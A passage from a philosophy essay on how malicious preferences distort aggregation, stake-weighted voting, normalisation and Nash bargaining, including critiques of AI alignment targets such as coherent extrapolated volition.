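By following partial aggregation each day, she saves exactly half as many people from every kind of harm as she could have.

Wu replies that a series of right choices need not lead to a result that would be right to choose all at once. Suppose each extra second you suffer spares a hundred people an hour of great pain. You ought to accept each second, but it doesn't follow that you have to accept decades of agony. This is a good point about sacrifice, and it may deal with the corridor. It helps less with Ana's three days, because she isn't sacrificing anything. If she knows what is coming, she should surely plan ahead and save twice as many people. But Hart says we should treat choices as a single decision only when one limits another, and none of hers does.

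Kowalczyk's islands pose a different puzzle when there is fog. Ana's ship is next to one island and can reach one other, but she can't see which islands they are. She is equally likely to be near A and able to reach B, near B and able to reach C, or near C and able to reach A. In every case, partial aggregation favours the more distant island. Yet each islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whether Ana's policy is to go to the nearer island or the more distant one, and would wait longer, in great distress, if she went to the more distant one. All the islanders would therefore want her to go to the nearer one.

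She could judge each possible situation separately and go to the distant island, or judge each person's prospects and go to the nearer one. Prioritarians face much the same choice about whether to apply their extra weight before or after taking averages. Kowalczyk leaves the choice between the two methods to partial aggregationists.

### Trading lives for convenience

Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that most of us already accept that many small benefits can outweigh deaths. A lower national speed limit would save lives and cost most drivers only a little time, yet hardly anyone thinks a government must keep lowering it. If enough people's convenience can justify some extra deaths on the road, it is hard to insist that no number of headaches could justify a death.

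One reply is that drivers take the risk themselves. Suppose a higher limit saves each driver time worth 1 unit a year and adds a one-in-100,000 chance of death, an expected loss of 0.01. Every driver has better prospects with the higher limit, so nobody is sacrificing one person for others the way the viewers would sacrifice Jones. But a child who walks to school bears some of the risk and gets little of the benefit. Lazar also observes, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, that if we keep taking such small risks, some will eventually cause serious harm, and we know this when we take them.

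The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes a similar objection about medicine. Public health systems treat minor ailments with money that could save lives, and few people mind. Voorhoeve answers that minor ailments sometimes become dangerous, as when a cold leads to a lung infection. He adds that taxpayers may be willing to pay more for a system that treats minor ailments, in which case treating colds doesn't take money away from dying patients.

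He also mentions a case where money really was limited. In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, by cost-effectiveness. Capping teeth ranked above treating appendicitis that would otherwise be fatal. The public was outraged, as one would expect if people think like Voorhoeve. But the outrage may have come more from the thought of someone dying of a treatable illness than from any view about adding up claims.

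### What people say about such cases

Surveys give some support to partial aggregation. Voorhoeve reports one in which 532 people said whether a large enough number of cases of paraplegia, or of headaches, could take priority over a young adult's life.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Paraplegia could, headaches could not | 63.9% |
| Neither could | 31.2% |
| Both could | 4.1% |
| Headaches could, paraplegia could not | 0.8% |

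Only about one in twenty-five gave the utilitarian answer. But most of the respondents were philosophy students in London or subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve thinks people interested in this question were probably overrepresented.

In *How do people balance death against lesser burdens?*, Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) presented similar dilemmas to a representative sample of 389 people in the UK. In an earlier summary, they reported that an overwhelming majority disagreed with the standard principles for setting health priorities. Under those principles, more severe harms take priority when the groups are equally large, and enough minor burdens can outweigh a death.

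But Luptakova and Voorhoeve also found, to their surprise, that 44% of respondents did not always put the more severe harm first when the two groups were equal in size. Voorhoeve's version of partial aggregation and the plain sum both imply that they should. A large part of the public therefore seems to reject something the two theories share, so it would be unwise to choose between them by counting their supporters.

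### A crowd that enjoys one person's suffering

If we simply add up gains and losses, 101 onlookers who each gain 1 outweigh a victim who loses 100. Partial aggregation with M set to 20 gives a better answer. It ignores any claim smaller than a twentieth of the competing one, so the onlookers' gains don't count against the victim's loss, however many onlookers there are.

However, it gives this answer because each onlooker gains so little, and it would protect the victim equally if the crowd were innocently watching football. If the victim would lose only 5, say by being mocked on television, each onlooker's gain counts, and six onlookers are enough to outweigh the loss. An objection to the cruelty itself would still apply when the cruelty was petty.

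The protection also disappears when the haters have more at stake. The seven people who would each gain 10 from a fire in which Ana loses 60 pass the test, since 20 × 10 is more than 60. Partial aggregation then implies that the house should be left to burn, as the plain sum does. Voorhoeve's version also makes Boris's claim stronger if he is already miserable, as the priority view does.

The rule is designed to protect one person from a crowd, but it can even give a worse result than simply adding up the losses. Imagine that Boris will have a breakdown, a loss of 100, unless he can play a spiteful trick that would cause each of a thousand neighbours a loss of 2. Together the neighbours would lose 2,000, so a utilitarian would stop him. But 20 × 2 is only 40, less than Boris's 100, so under the rule none of their claims counts against his, and he may play the trick.

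Judging people by their prospects also makes the original case worse. Suppose the organisers of a cruel show will pick their victim by lot from a minority of 50,000 people. The victim will lose 100, so each member of the minority has an expected loss of 100 ÷ 50,000 = 0.002. That is far too small to count against a spectator's gain of 1, so a single spectator would be enough to justify the show. Anyone who wants partial aggregation to protect minorities should therefore look at what will happen to the victim, whoever it turns out to be, and accept the resulting difficulties about risk.

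Voorhoeve's rationale is a better defence than his arithmetic. He doesn't discuss malice, because he is writing about public decisions that relieve naturally occurring harms. But he takes his idea of sympathy from Adam Smith, for whom sympathising with someone means imagining yourself in his position with morally proper desires and emotions, whatever he actually feels. Someone with proper desires wouldn't want to see a victim suffer, and wouldn't be heartbroken that Ana's house was still standing. Ana could therefore refuse to count the crowd's wishes, however strong, and this would also rule out Boris's trick.

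This is very close to Harsanyi's reason for leaving malice out, and it depends on the same judgement that malice is wrong. It also raises the question of whether Boris's breakdown counts, since a man with proper desires wouldn't have it. But Ana can still sympathise with his wish not to be ill, so the breakdown can give him a relevant claim to treatment, though not to a victim.

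## Giving people a say in proportion to what they stand to lose

So far, Ana has made the decisions herself and tried to weigh everyone's interests fairly. A town could instead let the people affected vote, but it would have to decide how much influence each person gets. Boris's hatred would then matter in a new way, because he could use his vote against Ana as well as for himself.

### Who gets a vote

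The *all-affected principle* holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to the Codex of Justinian, a collection of Roman law, and report that many people credit its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw that it had strange implications. A friend in Latin America suggested to him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

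Goodin, who also proposed filtering out nasty preferences, accepts conclusions like this. According to Fung and Gray, he has argued that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them. A narrower version would include only the people a decision actually affects, but who they are depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who the voters are. Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, defends this version against Goodin's charge that it is incoherent. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees with Goodin on this point, but concludes that his version can't draw the boundaries of an electorate, which is what the principle was meant to do.

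Counting malicious wishes would widen those boundaries further. If having a wish frustrated counts as being affected, a man on another continent could get a vote on where Ana's town puts its rubbish dump simply because he hates her.

Goodin does limit what people may vote on. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), he says that the all-affected principle only determines who should vote on matters that we should settle by voting. Other principles determine which matters those are, including the principle that public decisions should not intrude on people's private lives. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he argues that even an ideal democracy would have some limits on what people may vote on. So the town can refuse to hold a vote on burning down Ana's house, but it still has to decide where to put the dump.

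### Votes in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their *stakes*, or how much the decision affects their interests. They think equal votes are fine in a national election, where everyone has roughly the same stakes. But when stakes are very unequal, equal votes allow people with little at stake to impose a large loss on someone else.

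Suppose moving the town market would be worth 3 to each of ten shoppers, but Carl would lose 50 because his café depends on it. With equal votes, the market moves by ten votes to one. If votes are proportional to stakes, it stays by 50 to 30. The weighted vote picks the option with the higher total welfare because it adds up the same gains and losses.

To see why, take two options, x and y. Give each person i a weight equal to the size of the difference between ui(x) and ui(y), and suppose everyone votes for the option that is better for him. Then

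votes for x = the sum of ui(x) − ui(y) over everyone who is better off with x

votes for y = the sum of ui(y) − ui(x) over everyone who is better off with y

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the sum of ui(x) − ui(y) over the whole town, which is W(x) − W(y). So x wins exactly when its total is higher. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove this for the priority view as well, where the weight is the difference between g(ui(x)) and g(ui(y)).

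The weights also prevent circular results. Suppose there are three possible sites for the market.

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Boris | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Carl | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 12 | 5 |

With equal votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. With weighted votes, B beats A by 3 to 2, B beats C by 10 to 3, and A beats C by 10 to 4. This ranks the options B, then A, then C, the same order as their totals. The weights have to be worked out separately for each pair. Ana's weight, for example, is 1 when the choice is between A and B, and 10 when it is between A and C.

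Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that voting can still be useful when the town knows everyone's stakes, because the town may know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. For example, a new dam obviously matters most to the farmers on the river, but some of them may want it and others may not.

In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) also want votes to be proportional to stakes, but they reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of measuring stakes. They worry that it would give more say to a badly off person whom a decision barely affects than to a well-off person whose plans depend on it. This seems to be mostly a misreading. In the theorem, a person's weight depends on how much the choice changes his situation. Being badly off increases his weight, but it can't give him a large stake in a choice that barely affects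 him.

### When hatred counts as a stake

The derivation works whatever u measures. If u measures how far people's preferences are satisfied, a hostile wish counts as a stake like any other. Suppose the dump can go next to Ana's house or in an old quarry, and the site by her house would be 60 worse for her. Seven neighbours who would each get 10 from her misery outvote her by 70 to 60. If Boris has made hating her the centre of his life and satisfying his wish is worth 61 to him, he can outvote her by himself.

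So the more obsessively someone hates Ana, the more votes they get, and they lose those votes if they stop hating her. The priority view makes this worse if Boris is also miserable. On the earlier figures, his disappointment would give him twice as many votes as Ana would get for the loss of her house.

Counting hatred as a stake also undermines one of the main attractions of proportionality. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that proportionality supports individual rights, because a person should have all the power over matters in which only she has a stake, such as what she thinks. But if Boris's annoyance counts as a stake, there are very few such matters, and even Ana's choice of paint becomes a decision for the town.

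Brighouse and Fleurbaey would probably object if the town tried to solve this by taking votes away from malicious people. They think a voting system should take account of moral competence only where it can be measured in a publicly defensible way, as with an age limit for children, and should treat everyone above a threshold equally. They also think it is usually wrong to stop criminals voting, since criminals still have stakes in what the government does. If they are right, Boris should keep his vote, and the town has to decide which of his concerns can add to the vote's weight.

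### What should count as a stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that in typical uses of their principle, feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to give someone extra power. They would measure stakes by a theory of justice, and the main theories treat Boris's hatred quite differently.

| What counts as a stake | Boris's votes on the dump | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any preference | The stronger his hatred, the more he gets | Obsession brings power |
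| His own welfare | Votes for how the dump affects his life | He can still cast them out of malice, and his pleasure at Ana's misery may count |
| His rights or most important interests | Votes only if the dump threatens one of these | The town has to agree on what they are |

Welfare seems a natural measure of what people stand to lose, since it gives Boris a say about smells and traffic but none for an unnoticed wish. It doesn't ensure that he votes for his own interests, which the derivation also assumes, and he may not. Suppose he lives next door to Ana. A dump beside their houses would be 30 worse for her and 40 worse for him, but he would put up with the smell to see her suffer. The more the dump would hurt him, the more votes the town gives him, and the more easily he can force it on her. Here he gets 40 votes and uses them all to choose the site that is worse for both of them.

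Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that people may vote for the common good instead of their own, and that this needn't be a problem because it adds to the majority for good options. Voting out of malice reduces that majority, so removing malice from the weights is not enough if people can still vote out of malice.

A narrower definition would give Boris fewer votes to misuse. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren (2024) bases people's claim to a say on their essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Angell and Huseby start from autonomy, or being the author of one's own life. In a note, they assume without argument that any reasonable version of the all-affected principle needs a moral filter to exclude interests in harming others.

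That filter achieves much of what Harsanyi's exclusion of malice did, and it needs the same kind of defence. Angell and Huseby complain that Brighouse and Fleurbaey build a theory of justice into the voting weights before citizens have had a chance to vote on it. Their own filter is open to the same objection, although far more people would accept a ban on counting cruelty than a full theory of justice. Graham adds in *Are All Preferences Nosy?* that the case against nosy preferences has to appeal partly to the consequences of acting on them, and that every other preference shares some of their objectionable features. This suggests that the filter should exclude only malice, not every wish that affects other people.

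### Measuring how much people care

To weight votes by stakes, a town has to find out how much each person has at stake. It could ask people how strongly they feel, but anyone who wanted more votes could exaggerate.

Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca suggest giving everyone the same total number of votes to divide among the decisions that affect them. This discourages exaggeration, because a vote used on the dump can't be used on the school. Angell and Huseby object that people who have more at stake overall end up with too little control over their own lives. The system also favours people who are obsessed with a single decision. If everyone has 100 votes a year, Boris can use all of his on the dump. Ana then has to use all of hers to tie with him, which leaves her no say about her children's school, and she would still lose if a second enemy voted with Boris.

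Another approach is *normalisation*, which means rescaling each person's utilities so that they can be compared with everyone else's. In the simplest version, *range normalisation*, each person's worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to give everyone's utilities the same *variance*, which is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. They mainly discuss people who are unsure which moral theory is true, but think their arguments are also relevant to comparisons between people.

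Variance normalisation aims to give everyone an "equal say". Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no effect on the result, so a person's say is measured by how far his utilities are from complete indifference. With the usual geometric notion of distance, this depends on the variance of his utilities. Variance normalisation also equalises how much the group's decision improves, by each person's own standards, when that person gets slightly more weight.

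Accurate Democracy's *PoliticalSim software* describes a voting system of this kind, called standard-score voting. Voters score the candidates, and the system rescales each ballot's scores before adding them to the totals, so a voter gains nothing by multiplying all his scores by ten.

But rescaling can also remove the differences that proportional voting was meant to reflect. If the quarry and the site by Ana's house are the only options, variance normalisation gives everyone with a preference a score of +1 for one site and −1 for the other. Ana's loss of 60 then counts for no more than a neighbour's gain of 10, and two hostile neighbours can outvote her. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid this by normalising over all the decisions a person might face, so that some decisions can matter much more to that person than others. This requires a list of every possible option and a weight for each,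 and a very long list creates a different problem.

### One voter against eight billion

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg considers an advanced AI that adds up everyone's variance-normalised utilities and carries out the option with the highest total. Almost everyone has ordinary preferences, with many options close to the best and many close to the worst. But one man, Bob, wants exactly one outcome and regards all others as equally bad. Cederborg argues that Bob gets his way even if billions of people consider his outcome the worst possible.

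A simplified version shows how. Suppose there are N options, all with equal weight in the calculation. After normalisation, Bob's utilities have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If his favourite has utility a and every other option has utility b, then

a + (N − 1)·b = 0

(a² + (N − 1)·b²)/N = 1

The solution is a = √(N − 1) and b = −1/√(N − 1). The gap between them is N/√(N − 1), which is close to √N when N is large.

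An ordinary person who thinks half the options are good and half are bad has utilities of +1 and −1, a gap of 2. Suppose everyone except Bob agrees that his favourite is bad and that some other option is good. Bob outvotes them if the gap between his utilities for those two options is more than twice the number of other people.

| Number of options | Bob's gap | Ordinary people he can outvote |
|---|---|---|
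| 10 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 10,001 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000,001 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 8 billion |

The last number of options is easier to reach than it looks. Just 68 yes-or-no details give about 3 × 10²⁰ possible outcomes, and an AI that could reorganise the world would have far more than 68 details to decide.

Cederborg says two other methods that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider have the same problem. One equalises the average distance from each person's median option. This makes Bob's gap equal to N, so he needs only about 16 billion options, which 34 yes-or-no details are enough to produce.

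### What gives Bob his power

Bob doesn't need to care very much. Normalisation ignores how strongly he feels compared with other people, so he would win even if he were only mildly disappointed by every other outcome. He wins because his preference is so narrow. If he were equally happy with a fraction p of the options and equally unhappy with the rest, his gap would be

1/√(p(1 − p))

If only one option in a million would satisfy him, he could outvote about 500 ordinary people. If half the options would satisfy him, his gap would be 2, the same as theirs.

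Ordinary hatred therefore brings no advantage under this method. If Boris only wants Ana to be miserable, and she is miserable in half of all possible outcomes, he has the same gap as anyone else. But suppose he will accept only outcomes in which each of 68 people is miserable, and each is miserable in half the outcomes, independently of the others. Then only one outcome in 2⁶⁸ satisfies him, and he outvotes everyone else in the world combined. Someone who would accept only outcomes in which all 68 are happy would have the same power. The method rewards refusing to compromise, whether the person is cruel or kind. Bargaining with a lottery as the fallback would instead give an advantage to people who want to do others serious harm.

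The example also depends on how one counts options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would weight each option by its prior probability, so Bob would have much less power if his favourite were fairly likely. But one exact arrangement of the world would be very improbable on any measure that spreads its weight widely. Merging options helps only if nobody cares about the difference between them. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* includes a condition of this kind, called "cloning indifference", among its tests for normalisation methods. Billions of people care about different details, so few options would merge.

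Bob's opponents would have more power if they especially dreaded his favourite option. Suppose each of them thinks one in every million options is terrible, Bob's favourite among them, and the rest are all equally good. Each opponent's gap is then about 1,000 instead of 2. This raises the number of options Bob needs to about 6.4 × 10²⁵, but adding 18 more yes-or-no details would create that many.

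The case is much less worrying for a town choosing among ten possible sites for a dump. Bob could outvote one ordinary person there, but not two. He is dangerous only if a procedure chooses from a vast number of options, carries out the winner without limits, and gives weight to someone with preferences like his. A real person who cares about nothing but one exact arrangement of the world is hard to imagine, but if even one existed, a procedure meant to include everyone would give that person weight.

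Range normalisation would stop Bob, because nobody's gap could be more than 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject it because it gives too much influence to a moral theory that puts almost every option into one of two categories. A hater can sort options this way too. If Boris cares only whether Ana is ruined, and a fire would ruin her, his gap on the fire is the full 1. Ana can imagine much worse things than losing her house, such as years of torture, so her gap might be only 0.1. Boris would then outvote Ana and eight friends who would each lose as much as she would.

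Neither result shows that power shouldn't be proportional to stakes. If stakes are real differences in welfare, Bob's weight depends on how much better his life would go, and that gain is unlikely to match the losses of eight billion people. But this measure requires comparing one person's gains with another's, and normalisation was attractive because it seemed to avoid such comparisons.

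## How a wish to harm turns into bargaining power

Normalising people's preferences was supposed to avoid comparing one person's gains with another's, but it gave Bob control of everything. With bargaining, the town picks the deal that people would reach in a fair negotiation instead of adding up rescaled preferences. This avoids having to judge whether Boris gains more than Ana, but someone still has to say what happens if they can't agree.

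### The product of the gains

The mathematician John Nash worked out the standard theory for two people. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, starts with the outcomes they could bring about together and how much each of them likes each one. He also needs a *baseline*, the outcome that follows if they fail to agree. If dA and dB are Ana's and Boris's utilities at the baseline, his solution is the outcome x with the largest value of

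(uA(x) − dA) × (uB(x) − dB)

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter a few belongings. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 to him, for a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 20 to him, so he gains 12. On Jack's scale, what he gets is worth 9 and what he gives is worth 4, so he gains 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other trade has a higher product. If we multiplied all of Jack's numbers by ten, the product for every possible trade would be ten times as large and the same trade would still have the highest, so the method doesn't need a common scale.

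Nash derives the product from three main conditions. No available outcome should be better for both people than the one they choose. If they would choose an outcome from a long list, they should also choose it from a shorter list that includes it. And if their situations are perfectly symmetrical, they should gain equally. These conditions lead to the product because we can rescale the utilities so that the outcome with the highest product gives each person a gain of 1. No available outcome can then have gains that total more than 2, because some gamble between it and the first outcome would have a product above 1. The available outcomes therefore all belong to a longer, symmetrical list of outcomes whose gains total at most 2. From that list, the first and third conditions select a gain of 1 each, so by the second condition the two people should also choose it from the real list.

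### Making the other side's baseline worse

Suppose Ana and Boris can dig a well worth 20 units in total and split the value however they like by paying each other. The table shows how Nash's solution changes with the baseline.

| If they don't agree | Ana's baseline | Boris's baseline | Ana gets | Boris gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Boris burns her shed | −8 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
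| Boris burns her house | −60 | 0 | −20 | 40 |
| Boris burns her house and enjoys it | −60 | 10 | −25 | 45 |

In every row, Ana and Boris gain equally compared with the baseline. Each extra unit of harm that Ana would suffer without a deal therefore moves half a unit from her to Boris. In the last two rows, she gives him the whole value of the well and also pays him out of her own pocket, and he doesn't have to burn anything to get it.

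*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, an online essay by Diffractor, describes the same effect in a related theory of bargaining. Under that theory, someone who acquires a way to hurt an opponent can demand $500 for not using it if the opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid the harm. People therefore gain by inventing nastier ways to hurt each other.

Nash's original theory excludes such cases because it assumes that neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. Nash dropped this assumption three years later in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which extended the theory to situations where threats matter.

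### A parliament of moral theories

Philosophers have also used bargaining to decide what one person should do when she isn't sure which moral theory is true. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) proposes that she imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is. The delegates bargain and then vote. If she gives utilitarianism a 10% chance and egoism 90%, she will mostly act in her own interest, but the utilitarian delegates can trade away their votes on minor matters to win on the ones they care about most.

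With ordinary voting, the egoists would win every vote, so they would have no reason to trade. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, so that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea with the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her hundred delegates care only about human welfare and prefer the pie. Thirty care about pigs but not clams, ten care about both, and twenty forbid pork. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, although only ten delegates insist on it. Nobody strongly objects to curry, and the delegates who object to the other dishes have a reason to bargain against even a small chance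 of those dishes being chosen.

Newberry and Ord also think the parliament resists *fanaticism*, in which an unlikely theory dominates a decision because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. A theory's delegates get votes based only on how likely the theory is, so they can't get more by exaggerating the stakes. But they can get concessions if the other delegates dread what they would do if they won. This rarely matters when the delegates represent moral theories, because they disagree about what to do but seldom want to hurt each other. It can matter more when they represent people, who sometimes do want to hurt each other.

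### When the delegates stand for people

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky borrowed the parliament for coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an advanced AI should do what people would want if they were better informed and more reflective. In this version, each delegate represents a person. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, one attraction is that a small group with strong feelings could outweigh a large group with weak ones. For example, animal-rights activists could prevent cruelty to animals if most people didn't care much about the issue.

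Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, points out that the same feature helps people who want to hurt others. Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. The fanatics' delegates will vote for that punishment unless the other delegates offer them something better than a small chance of getting it. The other delegates can offer to vote for a lesser punishment, and they will if even a small chance of the worst one seems more terrible to them.

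Suppose that a share p of the population would create an outcome worth −H to everyone else, and that the rest would create one worth +G to themselves. From the lottery, the others expect

(1 − p)G − pH

In a note he added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky uses G = 1, H = 100 and p = 1%. The others then expect 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. If having no resources but living in peace is worth 0, they would rather hand over all their resources than face the lottery. This is true whenever p is greater than

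G/(G + H)

which is about 0.99% here. If H were a million, about one person in a million would be enough.

A smaller group can still extract a lot. If the others keep a share s of the resources, worth sG to them, they will accept any deal in which sG is more than they expect from the lottery. So they would give up a share of up to p + pH/G. If p is 0.5% and H is 100 times G, that is just over half. If nobody wanted to hurt anyone, H would be 0 and the group could get only its own 0.5%.

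These figures are the most the others would concede, and the hostile group might settle for much less, since it has only a small chance of winning. Nash's solution has to account for the size of each group. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, do this for moral theories by raising each theory's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying the gains together. If people can divide resources freely, each group then gets its baseline plus a share of the surplus proportional to its weight.

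Suppose all the resources are worth 1 to whichever group has them, and Hell is worth −H to the others, with H = 100. In a lottery, the hostile group has a 1% chance of winning, which matches its share of the population. If it won, it would take everything and also create Hell for the others, though it values creating Hell so little that we can ignore that value. The hostile group's baseline is its expected value from the lottery, 0.01, and the others' is 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. The surplus from bargaining is therefore 1 − 0.01 + 0.01 = 1. The hostile group gets its baseline of 0.01 plus 1% of the surplus, or 2% of the resources, which is twice its share of the population. It would get everything only if H reached 9,900.

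Yudkowsky's figures show what such a group could get if it bargained very hard, and Nash's solution would require a worse Hell. But Cederborg argues that a clever enough AI could always think of something far worse than whatever the fanatics demand. The hostile group also needs only a slight preference for cruelty, because whoever wins the lottery gets everything he wants and gives up nothing by hurting people. The others therefore have to bargain as if he will hurt them.

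The other delegates make concessions to avoid the hostile group winning a lottery, but the lottery never happens, and in an actual vote the group would lose by 99 to 1. The deal still takes effect because the delegates vote for it and the AI carries it out.

Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg that this is more than enough reason not to use the lottery as a baseline. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to carry out his proposal.

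### Threats and sincere wishes

The others could refuse to pay, which is often a good response to a threat. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling discusses threats to do something that the person making the threat would have no reason to do, either before or after the other side refuses. For example, a union might threaten a costly strike over a few cents an hour. To be believed, the union has to commit itself, perhaps by staking its reputation on the strike.

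Suppose the effort and risk of starting a fire count as −3 for Boris. If he only wants money and doesn't care about the fire, he gets −3 by burning the house after Ana refuses to pay and 0 by going home. If he also knows that she never pays, he has no reason to threaten her. But if the fire is worth 10 to him, he gets 7 by burning the house, and her refusal doesn't deter him because he wasn't trying to change her mind.

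Schelling says someone could make a threat credible by pretending to want revenge so badly that he doesn't care what happens to him, but thinks this is probably easiest for "the truly revengeful". Cederborg's fanatics are in that position because they honestly think heretics should suffer, and would vote for it even if nobody had offered them a deal. If the other delegates refuse to bargain, the fanatics vote for the worst punishment and the others are left with the lottery they were trying to avoid.

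Diffractor's essay proposes a baseline that strategic threats can't affect. Each side's fallback has to be what it would really do for its own sake if the talks failed, given what the other side would do. An extortionist who gains nothing from a fire can't include one in his fallback, so Ana and Boris are back to 10 each. If Boris sincerely wants the fire, however, setting it is his best response, and it stays in the baseline. A reader's reply to the essay adds that people would then have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining. For example, someone might gain by learning to hate Ana, even if he couldn't gain by pretending to.

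That is also a good reason not to reward sincere hatred, but people who already hate others won't stop just because it isn't rewarded. A procedure that doesn't reward them has to leave what they would do out of the baseline. Schelling describes something similar in trade talks. If two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, one can threaten to raise an unrelated tariff as punishment unless the rules keep all other tariffs off the agenda.

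### Other baselines

The simplest change would be to tell the delegates truthfully that the option with the most votes will win. But the lottery was meant to stop a majority from ignoring everyone else. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines that 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49%. They would drop the idea immediately with the lottery but get their way without it, even though they barely care.

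Bargaining can also start from a baseline other than the lottery. The table applies Nash's solution to these baselines for a hostile 1%. It uses the assumptions above, except that where hurting others requires the group to use its own resources, the group is assumed to be just cruel enough to find doing so worthwhile.

| Baseline | Hostile group's share if H = 100 | If H = 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Each group gets its worst efficient outcome | Everything | Everything |
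| Lottery | 2% | Everything |
| Everyone gets an equal share of resources and may use it to harm others | 2% | Everything |
| Everyone gets an equal share but may not use it to harm others | 1% | 1% |
| Nothing happens | 1% | 1% |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the first baseline for moral theories. An outcome is efficient if no alternative is better for one party without being worse for another. If nobody wanted Hell, it wouldn't be efficient, so it wouldn't affect the baseline. But if one group sincerely prefers Hell to every alternative, it is efficient, and the others' baseline falls to −H.

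The third baseline resembles a proposal in *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) to give each moral theory a share of a person's resources before the bargaining starts. This can turn out as badly as a lottery. If resources that could produce a good worth 1 could instead produce a harm of 100, a hostile 1% could do harm worth 1 with its own share while the others produce good worth 0.99, so the total is −0.01 again. The one improvement is that hurting people now uses up resources, so someone with only a slight taste for cruelty would rather spend his share on himself. A group of such people would get only its own 1%.

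*Doing nothing* removes H from the calculation, but it isn't always harmless. Suppose Ana's house will flood unless she and Boris, whose house is safe on a hill, repair the river wall together. If they do nothing, she loses 60 and he gains 10 from watching the flood. These baselines are the same as when he burns her house down and enjoys it, so Nash's solution again rewards him for her misfortune.

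It might help to treat what people could do on their own as a limit on the deal instead of as its starting point. Ray and Vohra (2024) work out a solution of this kind for groups within a larger negotiation. If we applied the idea to Ana, Boris and the well, the baseline would stay at 0 for both, but Boris would have to get at least the 10 that a fire would be worth to him. An even split already gives him that, so his hatred gains him nothing. If the fire were worth 14 to him, his hatred would still gain him something, but he would get only 14, compared with 47 if the fire were the baseline.

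A baseline in which everyone *respects everyone else's rights* goes further. It rules out the fire altogether, which restores Nash's original assumption that nobody can affect another person without his consent. Even so, Boris's hatred can improve his share. Suppose he will never harm Ana, but every unit she gains bothers him as much as losing half a unit. If she gets a from the well and he gets b, the product to maximise is

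a × (b − a/2), where a + b = 20

The product is largest when a is about 6.7 and b is about 13.3. Boris gets twice as much as Ana without threatening anything, because Nash's solution compensates him for how much he dislikes her success. A better baseline can't prevent this, so the town also has to leave his hostility out of u.

Cederborg's own repair does this by having the AI ignore any preference about a person unless it counts as concern for her well-being or she approves of the AI considering it. Ana and Boris would then split the well equally, and the heretics would have nothing to fear from the fanatics' votes. Unlike Dworkin's exclusion of all external preferences, the rule still counts a mother's hopes for her daughter. It needs a standard for what counts as concern, since a fanatic may believe that punishment will save a heretic's soul. It also needs a way to tell which preferences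 are about a person. Boris's vote to put the dump beside Ana's house might be about her or about the dump.

The last option is to let the lottery's winner choose *only changes that harm nobody*, which is how the AI researcher known as davidad interprets the lottery. No one could then choose Hell, so the hostile group would lose its advantage. Cederborg objects that with billions of people, everything a powerful AI could do, including doing nothing, would make somebody worse off, so the winner would have no options.

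This objection is very strong if the AI counts every preference. A man who wants everyone else to suffer is worse off, by his own standards, whenever anyone's life improves. The rule would stop him from demanding Hell, but it would also let him veto any improvement, including every cure and every harvest. If the baseline is what would happen without the AI, doing nothing passes the test, but it may be the only option that does.

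The objection is weaker if the AI ignores hostile preferences. An AI that made the world much richer could compensate most people who lost money or status, and it wouldn't owe the man anything for his disappointment. But among eight billion people, there would probably still be someone whom no payment could satisfy, such as a believer who can't bear to see her holy site change. One such person could block a change that helped everyone else.

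## How common wishes to harm are, and whether they survive reflection

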